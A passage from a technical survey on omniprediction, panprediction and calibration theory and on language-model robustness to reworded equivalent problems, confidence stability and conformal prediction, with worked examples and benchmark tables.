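3. Switch back to the real outcomes. If the predictor is multiaccurate, the pair (rival's output, outcome) also keeps its distribution, so the rival's average loss does not change either.

The user's real loss is therefore no higher than the rival's. If calibration holds only up to an error of ε₁ and multiaccuracy up to ε₂, the user loses at most ε₁ + ε₂ more than the rival. As in the exact-transfer identity, a loss carries over because it depends only on a pair whose distribution stays the same.

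This version of multiaccuracy is stricter than comparing group averages. For every rival and every value it can output, the average prediction on the questions where the rival outputs that value must match the share of yes outcomes on those questions. The constant 0.5 in the three-bit example fails this test because the answer is always yes when the sum of the bits is 0. So the result does not contradict the counterexample.

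### Panprediction

An omnipredictor competes with the rules in C on the population as a whole but may still do badly in one part of it. For example, the predictor in the table for groups A and B is calibrated and multiaccurate, and its overall Brier score of 0.24 is better than the 0.25 of a rule that always outputs 0.5. But within group A it scores 0.26, which is worse than that rule's 0.25.

*Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to groups. Its motivating example is a hospital where an intensive-care doctor, a discharge planner and an actuary all use the same risk predictions, each with a different loss and a different set of patients. The developer fixes a collection of losses, a collection of groups and a class of rules for comparison. For every loss and every group, a panpredictor must do nearly as well as the best rule in the class for that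 loss on that group. Its loss may exceed that rule's by at most ε divided by the square root of the group's share of the population. If ε is 0.01, the limit is 0.02 for a quarter of all patients and 0.1 for a group of 1%. Small groups get a weaker guarantee because they contribute fewer samples.

The method reduces the problem to step calibration, which requires the predictor's errors to roughly cancel on certain sets of questions. Each set is defined by a group, a rival rule and two thresholds, and contains the group's questions on which the prediction is below one threshold and the rival's output is below the other. If the errors roughly cancel on every such set, the predictor passes both the calibration and the multiaccuracy steps of the simulation argument, because step functions can approximate all the usual losses. Step calibration also requires less data than ordinary calibration,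 which examines every prediction value separately, even if only a few samples share it.

Gibbs and Tibshirani show that, with n samples, no method can guarantee that the larger of the calibration and multiaccuracy errors shrinks faster than n^(−2/5). The best omnipredictors achieve a rate of about n^(−1/2). For a million samples, ignoring constants, these rates give 0.004 and 0.001. Calibrated multiaccuracy is therefore enough for omniprediction, but other methods can achieve omniprediction with fewer samples.

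Balakrishnan and colleagues need about 1/ε² samples to learn a panpredictor that makes random choices and about 1/ε³ to learn a deterministic one. These sample sizes grow only logarithmically with the numbers of groups and rival rules. The 1/ε² rate is the best possible even for one loss on one group, so with random predictions the extra losses and groups require almost no extra samples. But random predictions are hard to audit, and two identical patients might receive different predictions.

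Making each of a predictor's random choices once and keeping it can break the predictor's calibration. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, give an example with two equally common questions, one whose answer is always no and one whose answer is always yes. On the first question, a predictor outputs 1/3 with probability 2/3 and otherwise outputs 2/3. On the second, it does the reverse. It is perfectly calibrated, since the answer is yes for a third of its predictions of 1/3 and for two thirds of its predictions of 2/3. But any fixed choice between 1/3 and 2/3 for each question leaves a calibration error of at least 1/6.

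Rare questions cause no such trouble, because many independent choices average out. Noarov and Roth therefore use part of the data to estimate an interval for the chance of a yes on each question. The interval is narrow for common questions and wide for rare ones. The random predictor must stay close to this interval, so fixing its choices does little harm. The table gives the resulting sample sizes, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

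| Goal | Random predictors | Deterministic, previous best | Deterministic, Noarov and Roth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε³ |
| Omniprediction | 1/ε² | 1/ε³ | 1/ε² |
| Panprediction | 1/ε² | 1/ε³ | 1/ε² |

For an error of 0.1, the figure in the top row falls from a million to a thousand. Gibbs and Tibshirani had already reached 1/ε² with a deterministic omnipredictor, but only for proper scoring rules.

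### When calibration is only approximate

Real predictors are never perfectly calibrated. Calibration error is usually measured as the average distance between each prediction and the share of yes outcomes at that prediction. This measure is unstable, because a small change in the predictions can change it a lot. If half of all answers are yes, a predictor that always outputs 0.5 has an error of 0. If it instead outputs 0.49 whenever the answer is no and 0.51 whenever the answer is yes, its error rises to 0.49.

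The smooth calibration error avoids these jumps. It is the largest possible average of w(p) × (y − p), where p is the prediction, y is the outcome, and w is a weight between −1 and 1 that changes by no more than the prediction does. Up to a constant factor, it measures how far the predictor is from the nearest calibrated one. But *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small smooth calibration error does not give users the classical guarantee. The paper's example again has two questions, one whose answer is always no and one whose answer is always yes. The user acts when the prediction is at least 0.5.

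| Predictor | Output when the answer is no | Output when it is yes | Smooth calibration error | Brier score | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.240 | 0% |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Bad | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.005 | 0.260 | 100% |

The good and bad predictors have almost the same smooth calibration error and similar Brier scores, but a user who trusts the bad one makes the wrong decision every time, when the opposite decision would have been right.

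Adding random noise to the predictions restores a version of the guarantee. If the noise is uniform between −σ and σ, a user who trusts the noisy predictions has regret of order σ + s/σ compared with the best way of using them, where s is the smooth calibration error. With σ = 0.1, users of the bad predictor are wrong 55% of the time, while the best rule based on the noisy predictions would be wrong 45% of the time, so their regret falls from 1 to 0.1. But the noise also makes users of the good predictor wrong 45% of the time instead of never.

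Another approach measures users' possible regret directly, as the largest improvement that any alteration of the predictions could produce under any proper scoring rule. In their 2025 paper on decision making, Gopalan and colleagues prove that no finite number of samples is enough to check this quantity if all alterations count. Suppose a predictor almost never repeats an output. The answers might be coin flips, or each output value might have its own fixed answer, which a user with the right lookup table could exploit. Samples in which no value occurs twice look the same in both cases. Allowing only alterations that vary gradually with the prediction does not help, because a tiny change around 0.5 can reverse a decision.

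The check becomes feasible if the alterations must preserve the order of the predictions, so that the higher of two predictions never ends up below the other. Most sensible uses of a forecast have this form. A standard repair, called Pool Adjacent Violators, replaces each prediction with the observed share of yes outcomes and merges neighbouring values that are out of order. The bad predictor has a share of 1 at 0.49 and a share of 0 at 0.51, so the algorithm merges them into a single prediction of 0.5. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the repaired predictor is at least nearly as good as every order-preserving alteration for all proper scoring rules at once.

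### What a user has to check

Such a guarantee covers a new purpose only if that purpose can be expressed through the losses, groups and comparison class that the developer fixed in advance. Suppose a hospital has a panpredictor for one illness, with age bands and diagnoses as its groups and small decision trees as its comparison class.

If a new drug makes treatment cheaper, the doctors can use the same predictions with a lower threshold. If they want to treat diabetics over 60 differently, diabetics over 60 must be one of the groups, since guarantees for diabetics and for people over 60 do not imply one for people who are both. A rule outside the comparison class, such as a neural network that reads X-rays, may do much better than the predictor. None of the guarantees apply to the chance that a patient has the illness and also misses work, because that is a different outcome.

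When a new question reaches the predictor through a reduction and the exact-transfer identity applies, multicalibration carries over to the translated predictor for every group that is still recognisable after the translation. In the teacher's task, friendship lists with at least five friendships become graphs with at least five edges, so a guarantee for those graphs also covers those lists. The graphs don't show which school a list came from, so the translated predictor may be miscalibrated for lists from one particular school. A model given the teacher's wording directly may make different predictions, so its calibration needs a separate test.

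The distribution must also stay the same, although a shift towards older patients is harmless if the collection of groups and weights includes the corresponding reweighting and the risk at each age has not changed. Another hospital, however, may have patients with the same ages and diagnoses but a higher rate of illness. Only outcomes from the new hospital could reveal this difference, because the recorded features would look the same in both places.

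## Do language models solve equivalent problems equally well?

Someone who types a problem into a language model applies no reduction, so the theorems about translated predictors do not cover the result. Researchers have instead tested models on several versions of the same problem. Small changes of wording usually lower scores by a few percentage points, and some larger changes lower them far more. In several of the studies, though, the versions are not fully equivalent, so part of the measured gap is not due to wording.

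### Textbook, everyday and inverted problems

The teacher's grouping problem comes from EHOP (Everyday Hard Optimization Problems), a data set that Duchnowski and colleagues built to compare different presentations of the same problem instances. It covers three problems that are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

- Graph colouring appears as grouping students, inviting former couples to separate birthday parties, and putting taekwondo opponents in separate warm-up rooms.
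- The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Its everyday versions are about selling lemonade, sightseeing in Paris and buying party decorations.
- The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Its everyday versions are about ordering daily tasks, varying an exercise schedule and seating United Nations representatives around a table with as little tension as possible.

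Every version also has an inverted form. In inverted graph colouring, any two unconnected nodes must have different colours. To keep the difficulty equal, the team replaced the list of connections with a list of the missing ones. The graph from the first section has edges 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4, so its inverted instance has edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. Nodes 1 and 3 must still have different colours, and the same two-colour solution is still the best.

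The inverted knapsack problem is to find the least valuable set of items that reaches a minimum weight. If all the items together weigh 8 kg and the original limit is 1 kg, the inverted minimum is 7 kg, and the best answer is the set of items that the original solution leaves out. The inverted traveling salesman problem replaces each distance with a constant minus that distance, and the goal becomes to find the longest trip.

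The table shows the percentage of 150 random instances that each of two models solved optimally. GPT-4o (August 2024) was told to think step by step, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, does so without being told. The everyday figures are averages over three versions.

| Problem | GPT-4o, textbook | GPT-4o, everyday | GPT-4o, inverted | DeepSeek-R1, textbook | DeepSeek-R1, everyday | DeepSeek-R1, inverted |
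|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 60.7 | 54.2 | 1.3 | 100 | 97.1 | 38.0 |
| Knapsack | 48.0 | 46.2 | 50.7 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 67.3 |
| Travelling salesman | 31.3 | 29.6 | 17.3 | 34.7 | 22.7 | 28.0 |

GPT-4o's accuracy on graph colouring falls by 59.4 points when the problem is inverted, but by only 2 to 7 points when it is put in everyday words. The effects on DeepSeek-R1 are irregular and not always smaller than those on GPT-4o. Its accuracy falls by 62 points on inverted colouring and by 12 on everyday versions of the travelling salesman problem, but rises by almost 5 on the inverted knapsack problem. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, loses 43 points on inverted colouring in its reasoning mode.

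Both conditions of the exact-transfer identity hold here by construction. A short program can recover the exact textbook instance from an inverted graph by listing the missing connections. A system that ran this program before consulting DeepSeek-R1 would therefore solve all 150 inverted colouring instances, whereas the model solved 38% of them when asked directly. For the knapsack problem, the same approach would lower the score from 67.3% to 62.7%.

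### Why inversion hurts

A model could fail an inverted problem by solving the textbook version instead, for example by missing the "un" in "unconnected". To check for this, Duchnowski and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o's wrong answers to inverted problems would have been optimal under the textbook rules. With a worked example in the prompt, the share averaged only 10% over the three problems. About 70% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces contained the name of the underlying problem, and those for inverted problems often contained a remark that the rules differed. Telling the other models which problem the question resembled closed the performance gap in only a few cases.

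In 93 of 100 DeepSeek-R1 failures that the team read, across all the problems, the model reached its limit of about 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) before settling on an answer. Its scores are therefore those of a predictor with a fixed budget. "Equal difficulty" in EHOP means that the best solutions correspond, but a model that converts an inverted graph back into the textbook one has to go through every pair of nodes, and nine nodes form 36 pairs. This extra work may explain part of the gap, and a larger budget could allow for it.

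Even the textbook scores depend heavily on the choice of instances. A simple rule, which starts with the node that has the most neighbours and gives each node in turn the lowest-numbered colour still available, finds the optimum for 98% of EHOP's random colouring instances. EHOP also tests models on a second set of instances, on which this rule fails. GPT-4o's textbook score fell from 60.7% on the random set to 25% on this harder one. DeepSeek-R1 still scored 98% on the textbook versions of the harder set, but only 23% on the inverted versions.

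### New names for the variables and new problems for the same proof

In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) distinguished two kinds of change to a problem. They built a dataset, PutnamGAP, from 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam competition, an advanced mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. They wrote five variants of each problem, so the dataset has 6,306 items, including the originals.

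Four of the variants only rename the variables, so the mathematics and the answer stay the same. In a problem from 1938, a buoy is made of a cylinder with a cone at each end, and the solver must find the shape with the greatest volume for a given surface area. The variants replace the radius r with "radius", "monument", "perimeterlength" or "qzxwvtnp".

The fifth variant, a "kernel" rewrite, changes the problem itself. The buoy now has a single, shorter cone, and the best ratio of height to radius rises from about 0.89 to about 1.55. The solver can still write down the volume and the surface area, eliminate a variable, differentiate and check the endpoints, so the variant tests whether a model can apply the same method to a different problem. A kernel rewrite is neither a reformulation nor a reduction, because no rule turns the new answer into the old one.

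Hao and colleagues tested 18 models. These are the accuracies, in percent, for five of them, all from 2024 or 2025.

| Model | Original | Descriptive names | Unrelated names | Misleading names | Garbled names | Kernel rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 72.9 | 63.5 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 56.6 | 55.9 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| o3 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
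| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | 23.0 | 22.2 | 21.7 | 21.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

Renaming lowered the scores of all 18 models by at most about 6 points. Kernel rewrites lowered the median model's score by 10.3 points and the strongest models' scores by 12 to 15.

Much of the accuracy loss on the kernel rewrites probably occurs because they are harder than the originals. A language model was shown both versions of each problem with their solutions, but wasn't told which was the original. It judged 487 rewrites harder and 27 easier. On the 537 pairs it judged equally difficult, average accuracy still fell by 3.4 points, from 21.5% to 18.1%, which is a third of the headline figure. Renaming lowered accuracy on the same problems by between 0.2 and 2.0 points.

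Hao and colleagues also report that, of the problems a model solved in their original form, the median model missed 40% after renaming and 70% after a kernel rewrite. The 40% is hard to interpret because the models answered each item only once. A model with a 60% chance of solving each problem would miss about 40% of the problems it had solved if it were asked them again unchanged. Overall accuracy changed little, so the models must also have solved many renamed problems that they had missed before.

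Another experiment gives firmer evidence that the two kinds of failure differ. The team took problems that four models had solved in their original form but missed in an altered form, and posed the altered versions again with the opening of an expert's solution attached. On renamed problems, the opening turned a wrong answer into a right one in 90 cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 28. On kernel rewrites, it did not significantly improve results.

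### Logically equivalent premises

Unlike renaming, the rewrites in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) change the structure of sentences while keeping their logic. Each question consists of some facts, some rules and a statement, and the model must decide what the facts and rules imply about the statement. A typical rule is that if Carlos is good at soccer, he joins the soccer club. An equivalent rule is that Carlos is not good at soccer or he joins the soccer club. Other rewrites add double negations or turn "not both" into "not the one or not the other".

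The team tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B, all from 2025. When a mixture of such rewrites replaced the original rules, 21.1% to 37.5% of the models' labels changed, and accuracy fell by up to 20 points. Unlike Hao and colleagues, the team also measured how often labels change when a model sees the same question twice. The rewrites changed about 20 percentage points more labels than repeating the question did. Explaining the rules of equivalence in the prompt hardly helped. On the mixed rewrites, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 67.7% to 70.4% and lowered Qwen3-Next-80B's from 66.9% to 66.1%.

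The rewritten rules may simply be harder to read. Few people would say "Carlos is not good at soccer or he joins the club," and some readers take "or" to exclude the case where both parts are true, which would change the meaning. To separate out the effect of difficulty, Liu and colleagues compared two rewritten versions with each other. Between the two, 12.5% of o3's answers went from right to wrong and 10.8% from wrong to right, so accuracy differed by only 1.7 points even though 23.3% of answers switched.

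An error rate can thus stay almost the same when questions are reworded, even though many individual answers change. A company that processes thousands of such questions may only care about the error rate, but a person who asks a single question gets an answer that depends considerably on their wording.

### Versions that are not equivalent

*Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest gaps. It describes the same logic circuits in 15 formats and asks how many outputs would change if one input flipped. The table gives the percent accuracy for nine of the formats.

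| Format | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 100 | 100 |
| Netlist, as in hardware design | 92.5 | 100 |
| List of nodes and connections | 90.0 | 100 |
| Ordinary English | 88.8 | 100 |
| Compact gate notation | 83.8 | 85.4 |
| Reverse Polish notation | 71.3 | 72.1 |
| Connection matrix | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| Partial truth table | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| Signal trace | 12.5 | 20.4 |

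Yang and colleagues describe the formats as strictly equivalent, but their own examples show that at least three are not.

- The compact notation writes the letter N for three different gates (NOT, NAND and NOR). A reader can recognise NOT because it has a single input, but cannot tell NAND from NOR.
- Reverse Polish notation puts each operator after its inputs, which works only if the reader knows how many inputs the operator takes. In these circuits, most kinds of gate can take two or three.
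- The signal trace shows the values that enter each gate but not where they come from, so nobody can work out what a flipped input would affect.

These translations lose information, and no model could reliably make up for the loss. The scores fit this explanation, since GPT-5-chat, the stronger model, reaches 100% on four formats but does hardly better than Qwen3-32B on the compact and reverse Polish notations. Both models also get the same score on the partial truth table, so that format may be defective too. The clearest evidence that format affects performance is that Qwen3-32B scores 100% with Boolean expressions but 88.8% in English, a gap that GPT-5-chat does not have.

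The team also examined Qwen3-32B's internal activations, averaged over each question. In the last layer, the format accounted for 96.8% of the variation between questions and the circuit for only 3.2%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model never forms a common representation of the circuit. However, the model answered at least 90% of the questions correctly in several formats, so it can reach the same answer even when its activations differ widely between formats.

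Writing a problem as a story can also make it ambiguous. *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (Nath, Graf and colleagues, 2026) presents 85 algebra problems as stories, as equations and as equations in words. In one story, George rides out of town at 20 miles per hour and walks back at 3, and the whole trip takes six hours. The question is how far he went. The matching equation, x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6, gives the distance out of town, about 15.7 miles. A model could reasonably take the question to mean the whole trip and answer 31.3 miles, which does not solve the equation.

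Other benchmarks pair problems that are similar but not equivalent. *ISOSCI*, by Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), contains 144 pairs of science problems that require the same steps but different facts. In one pair, the problems ask for the pressure of a gas and the acidity of a solution, and both require recalling a formula and inserting the numbers. The team compared reasoning models, or models in reasoning mode, with standard ones. In 63 of the 69 pairs where reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one, it did so for only one of the two problems. The team infers that reasoning mostly helps models retrieve facts and does little to help them carry out the steps.

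The results do not support so strong a conclusion. Reasoning cannot improve on a problem that the standard model already solves, so in many pairs only one problem could be gained. Some of the gains are probably also due to chance. With reasoning mode on, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8 problems and lost 9, and Qwen3-32B gained 21 and lost 20. Random changes like these would rarely affect both problems in a pair.

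### Wording or grading?

Some researchers doubt that models are as sensitive to wording as these studies suggest. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the reported sensitivity to rigid grading. If a grader accepts only "2", the answer "two groups" counts as wrong, and a rewording that leads a model to give the longer answer more often will look like a loss of ability.

Rigid grading affected some of the results above. Nath and colleagues marked any answer wrong if it included an explanation. When they asked for executable code instead of an answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed mostly because it broke the output rules, and rarely because its mathematics was wrong. In *ISOSCI*, about 23% of requests produced no valid response, which may help explain why o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 25 points below the non-reasoning GPT-4o-mini.

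Grading and formatting errors cannot account for all of the differences in performance. Language models graded the PutnamGAP answers using a reference solution and a scoring guide, and three graders from different companies agreed on at least 49 of 50 test cases. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the models chose among a few fixed labels, and the comparison with repeated runs would have revealed random grading errors. GPT-4o's fall to 1.3% on inverted graph colouring is also too large to attribute to formatting without further evidence, since the model followed the same output instructions on the textbook version.

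According to Hao and colleagues, the newer *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* of Golikov and colleagues (2026) applies 13 kinds of textual alteration to problems from the AIME, an American school competition, and finds frontier models largely resilient. This is broadly consistent with PutnamGAP, where the strongest models lost only a few points to renaming. The rewordings of Sayeedi and colleagues caused larger losses, but that team had selected them for their power to mislead, so the losses show how models cope with the worst of many rewordings rather than a typical one.

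Several tests include models from late 2025 or 2026, with mixed results.

- Nath and colleagues included GPT-5.2 among their five models and describe the gaps between story, equation and word equation as modest.
- DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Hao and colleagues tried on a sample of 100 Putnam problems, fell from 57% to 33% on kernel rewrites. That is a larger loss than any of the 18 older models had, although only 76 pairs were usable. Garbled names cost it 12 points and the other renamings 3 to 8. With four renamings tested on so few problems, only the garbled names gave a statistically significant loss, and a correction for the number of tests would remove even that.

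None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Those models would probably solve EHOP's small instances in nearly any wording, since DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, already solved at least 98% of the textbook colouring instances in both sets. If a model is right at least 99% of the time on both versions of a problem, its accuracy can differ by at most one point between them. Harder instances are therefore needed to tell whether the newest models have become robust to rewording or just find the current instances too easy.

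### Leaving the search to a solver

If a model cannot be trusted to solve every version of a problem directly, it can translate the problem and let conventional software solve it. Duchnowski and colleagues tried this with integer linear programs, which consist of linear inequalities over whole-number variables and a sum to minimise or maximise. The model writes code that sets up the integer program, a solver called Gurobi finds the optimum, and the model turns the output into an answer to the original problem.

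Gurobi guarantees the best solution to the program it receives. If the model omits the friendship between students 2 and 4, the solver may put student 1 in one group and students 2, 3 and 4 in the other. This solution is optimal for the program, but it puts two friends together, and the solver cannot detect the mistake. If the model misstates 10% of the problems and garbles 2% of the solver's replies, the whole system is right at least 88% of the time, provided that the solver always finishes. Both error rates depend on the model and the wording, and have to be measured.

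In EHOP they depended heavily on the wording. The table shows the percentage of instances solved optimally, this time with the solver.

| Problem | GPT-4o, textbook | GPT-4o, everyday | GPT-4o, inverted | DeepSeek-R1, textbook | DeepSeek-R1, everyday | DeepSeek-R1, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 56.0 | 12.2 | 14.7 | 91.3 | 97.1 | 51.3 |
| Knapsack | 89.3 | 81.8 | 88.7 | 98.0 | 99.3 | 98.7 |
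| Travelling salesman | 86.0 | 48.9 | 75.3 | 82.0 | 76.4 | 71.3 |

The solver greatly improved both models' results on the knapsack and travelling salesman problems, but on everyday versions of graph colouring, GPT-4o did much worse with the solver than without it. Errors grow with problem size, even though the translation lengthens only in proportion to the problem. On textbook graphs of 12 and 15 nodes, GPT-4o with the solver found the optimum less than 5% of the time.

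DeepSeek-R1's failures with the solver were often trivial. In 41 of 100 that the team examined, the model added code or commentary that broke the required format, and in 32 the Python code contained an error, most often an unclosed bracket. In another 20, the model copied the problem incorrectly, such as by omitting or inventing connections. A program can detect bad formatting and broken code and prompt the model to try again. Copying mistakes are more dangerous because the code still runs and produces a plausible answer.

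Liu and colleagues used translation differently, turning each logic question into a decision diagram, a graph that is identical for all logically equivalent rules once the order of the variables is fixed. Their system feeds an encoding of the diagram into a language model that also reads the original text, so the wording can still influence the answer. A system that used only the diagram would give the same answer to every version. In a small Llama model trained by reinforcement learning, the share of labels that changed under mixed rewrites fell from 37.1% to 16.6%. In a separate test with ordinary supervised training, writing the diagram out in the prompt slightly increased the share, from 19.0% to 21.3%.

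### Agents with a library of reductions

An agent can also look up a translation that someone has already tested. Pan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7, a model from 2026, access to their library of reductions. They asked it to split an organisation of 150 people into two teams so as to maximise the total of the scores between members of different teams. This is the maximum cut problem, described in everyday language. The agent had to recognise the problem, choose a solver and write the code, and the solver could run for 90 seconds.

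Without the library, the agent matched the best known result on 7 of 10 random instances, and its worst result was 19.1% too low. With web search, it matched the best known result on 8, but the other two runs failed completely. With the library, it matched the best known result on all 10, and the solver needed a third of the time, though the agent used almost twice as many tokens. Pan and colleagues attribute the misses to poorly chosen solvers, not to misunderstandings of the task. GPT-4o had trouble with everyday graph colouring, so these results suggest that newer models are better at recognising a problem in an everyday description, but the evidence is ten instances of one task.

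The library does not guarantee an optimal split. The agent chose simulated annealing, which makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about accepting bad ones. This method often finds good solutions but cannot prove them optimal. "Best known" here means only the best among the four set-ups the team compared. The library can also convert 129 of its 190 problem types to integer linear programming, where an exact solver can prove its solution optimal if it finishes in time.

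That proof carries over to the original problem only if every reduction on the route is correct. Pan and colleagues check each reduction with a round-trip test. The software translates a small example, solves the translation, converts the answer back and compares it with a direct solution of the example. A reduction that fails only on large or unusual instances could pass this test. Computer-checked proofs would rule out such failures, but they take much more work to write than the tests. The Coq Library of Undecidable Problems already contains such proofs for another class of reductions. Even a proved reduction starts from a formal problem, so the agent must still read the manager's description correctly and copy every score between 150 people without a mistake.

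## Do confidence and coverage guarantees survive rewording?

Rewording a problem can change a model's reported confidence without changing its answer. This matters when a system acts on that confidence, such as by showing answers with confidence of at least 0.8 and sending the rest to a person for checking. A calibration test with one wording supports using the same threshold for other wordings only if confidence relates to accuracy in the same way for them.

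### How stable is stated confidence?

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, kept each answer fixed and varied only the request for confidence. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answered the same trivia questions and then estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The team also requested this probability on a scale from 0 to 100 and, separately, the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 1.

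| Model | New request | Average change in confidence | Changed by 0.2 or more | Crossed the 0.8 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Scale from 0 to 100 | 0.084 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Probability of being wrong | 0.043 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Scale from 0 to 100 | 0.053 | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Probability of being wrong | 0.066 | 7.1% | 6.1% |

Only 99 questions were usable, so each row of the last column represents between four and nine answers. Nine crossings out of 99 are compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 16%. Some of Sonnet's crossings may also come from randomness in its output, which the team could not control. The team reports no test that repeated the original request unchanged.

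The sample contains even fewer mistakes, nine by DeepSeek and eight by Sonnet, too few to tell whether the new requests made the scores better or worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The bound from the first section doesn't settle this either, because an average change of 0.084 could shift the Brier score by up to 0.168, more than DeepSeek's entire score of 0.132 under the original request.

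Kale (2026), in *Look It Up*, reports high consistency across prompts for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 questions. The results may differ partly because some changes of prompt matter more than others. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested 11 models on four sets of factual questions. They kept the wording of each question fixed and separately varied the instruction to answer it, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", and the request for confidence.

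The robustness score is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence across prompts, averaged over questions. Stated confidence scored 0.986 when the answer instruction varied and 0.913 when the confidence request varied, which correspond to average standard deviations of 0.014 and 0.087. The 0.087 is slightly too high because two of the seven requests asked for a phrase instead of a number. The team converted "almost certain" to 0.95, so a model that outputs 1.0 on the numerical scales could not match it exactly with a phrase. The 0.014 excludes every prompt that changed the meaning of the answer, about a third of the prompts on two of the data sets.

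These averages hide large swings on single questions. One question asked which element with the symbol Ti has an atomic weight of 22. A Mistral model answered titanium under all ten instructions, but its stated confidence was 1 five times and 0 five times. The question mistakenly gives titanium's atomic number as its atomic weight, which may have affected the model's confidence only some of the time. Stable confidence can also be badly calibrated. On PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known facts, stated confidence had a robustness of 0.98 and a calibration error of 0.61.

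The order of the information can matter more than its wording. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, used artificial scenarios in which the exact probability of each of three possible states is known. Dixon recorded the probabilities that two small GPT models gave to three fixed responses, rather than asking the models for a number, and converted these into probabilities of the states with a fitted formula. Dixon measured each of 24 scenarios twice and checked whether the result stayed within a margin set in advance.

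| Change to the prompt | GPT-4.1-mini within the margin | Second model within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 93.8% | 100% |
| Evidence placed before the definitions of the states | 70.8% | 81.3% |

Both changes preserve all the information. Contradictory evidence moved the estimates in the right direction at least 95% of the time, so their stability was not just a result of ignoring the evidence. An evaluator who tests only paraphrases could therefore miss a larger effect, though 24 scenarios and two older models are a narrow basis for a general rule.

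Calibration can also change when the wording stays the same. When Kale turned on web search, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on 783 questions rose from 73% to 87%, but its calibration error rose from 0.08 to 0.21. Overconfidence, which is Kale's explanation, cannot explain all of that error, because a model that is right 87% of the time can be overconfident by at most 13 points on average.

### Split conformal prediction

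A system can output a set of candidate answers and guarantee its coverage, the probability that the set contains the correct answer, instead of relying on a stated confidence. Split conformal prediction is a standard way to do this. Suppose the teacher asks for the smallest number of groups needed to divide four students so that no two friends are in the same group. The possible answers are 1, 2, 3 and 4.

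1. Collect n questions with known answers that played no part in training the model. These are the calibration questions. Here n is 9.
2. Give each one a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. Suppose the nine scores, in order, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90.
3. Choose a target coverage, say 80%. Multiply it by n + 1 and round up, which gives 8. The eighth-lowest score, 0.60, becomes the threshold.
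4. For a new question, compute the score of every possible answer and keep those with a score of at most 0.60. If the model gives the four answers probabilities of 0.02, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.05, their scores are 0.98, 0.50, 0.57 and 0.95. The system outputs the set {2, 3}.

The guarantee requires the nine calibration questions and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution, for example, meet this requirement. The score of the new question's correct answer is then equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. The set contains the correct answer exactly when that rank is first to eighth, so the probability is 80%. If no scores tie, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration questions.

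This argument does not require the model to be accurate or calibrated. A poor model gives the correct answers high scores, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. But the argument fails if the new question differs systematically from the calibration questions. Suppose users phrase their questions in a way that raises the score of every correct answer by 0.2. With that phrasing, the correct answers to only six of the nine calibration questions, rather than eight, would have stayed below the threshold.

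### Rewording some of the questions or all of them

Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compare three settings.

- No rewording: the calibration questions and the new questions all have their original wording. They are exchangeable if they come from the same distribution.
- Rewording everywhere: a program rewords every question at random, independently of the others. It treats all questions alike, so every order is still equally likely and the guarantee still holds.
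- Rewording only at test time: the calibration questions keep their original wording, but the new ones arrive reworded. Exchangeability can fail, as in the example of the phrasing that raised every score.

The last setting is the realistic one, because a developer calibrates the system once and users then word their questions however they like. Xin and colleagues use a paraphrase-aware score for this setting. The system generates six paraphrases of the wording it receives and averages each possible answer's score across them, without scoring the received wording itself. For a calibration question these are paraphrases of the original, while for a new question they are paraphrases of a paraphrase.

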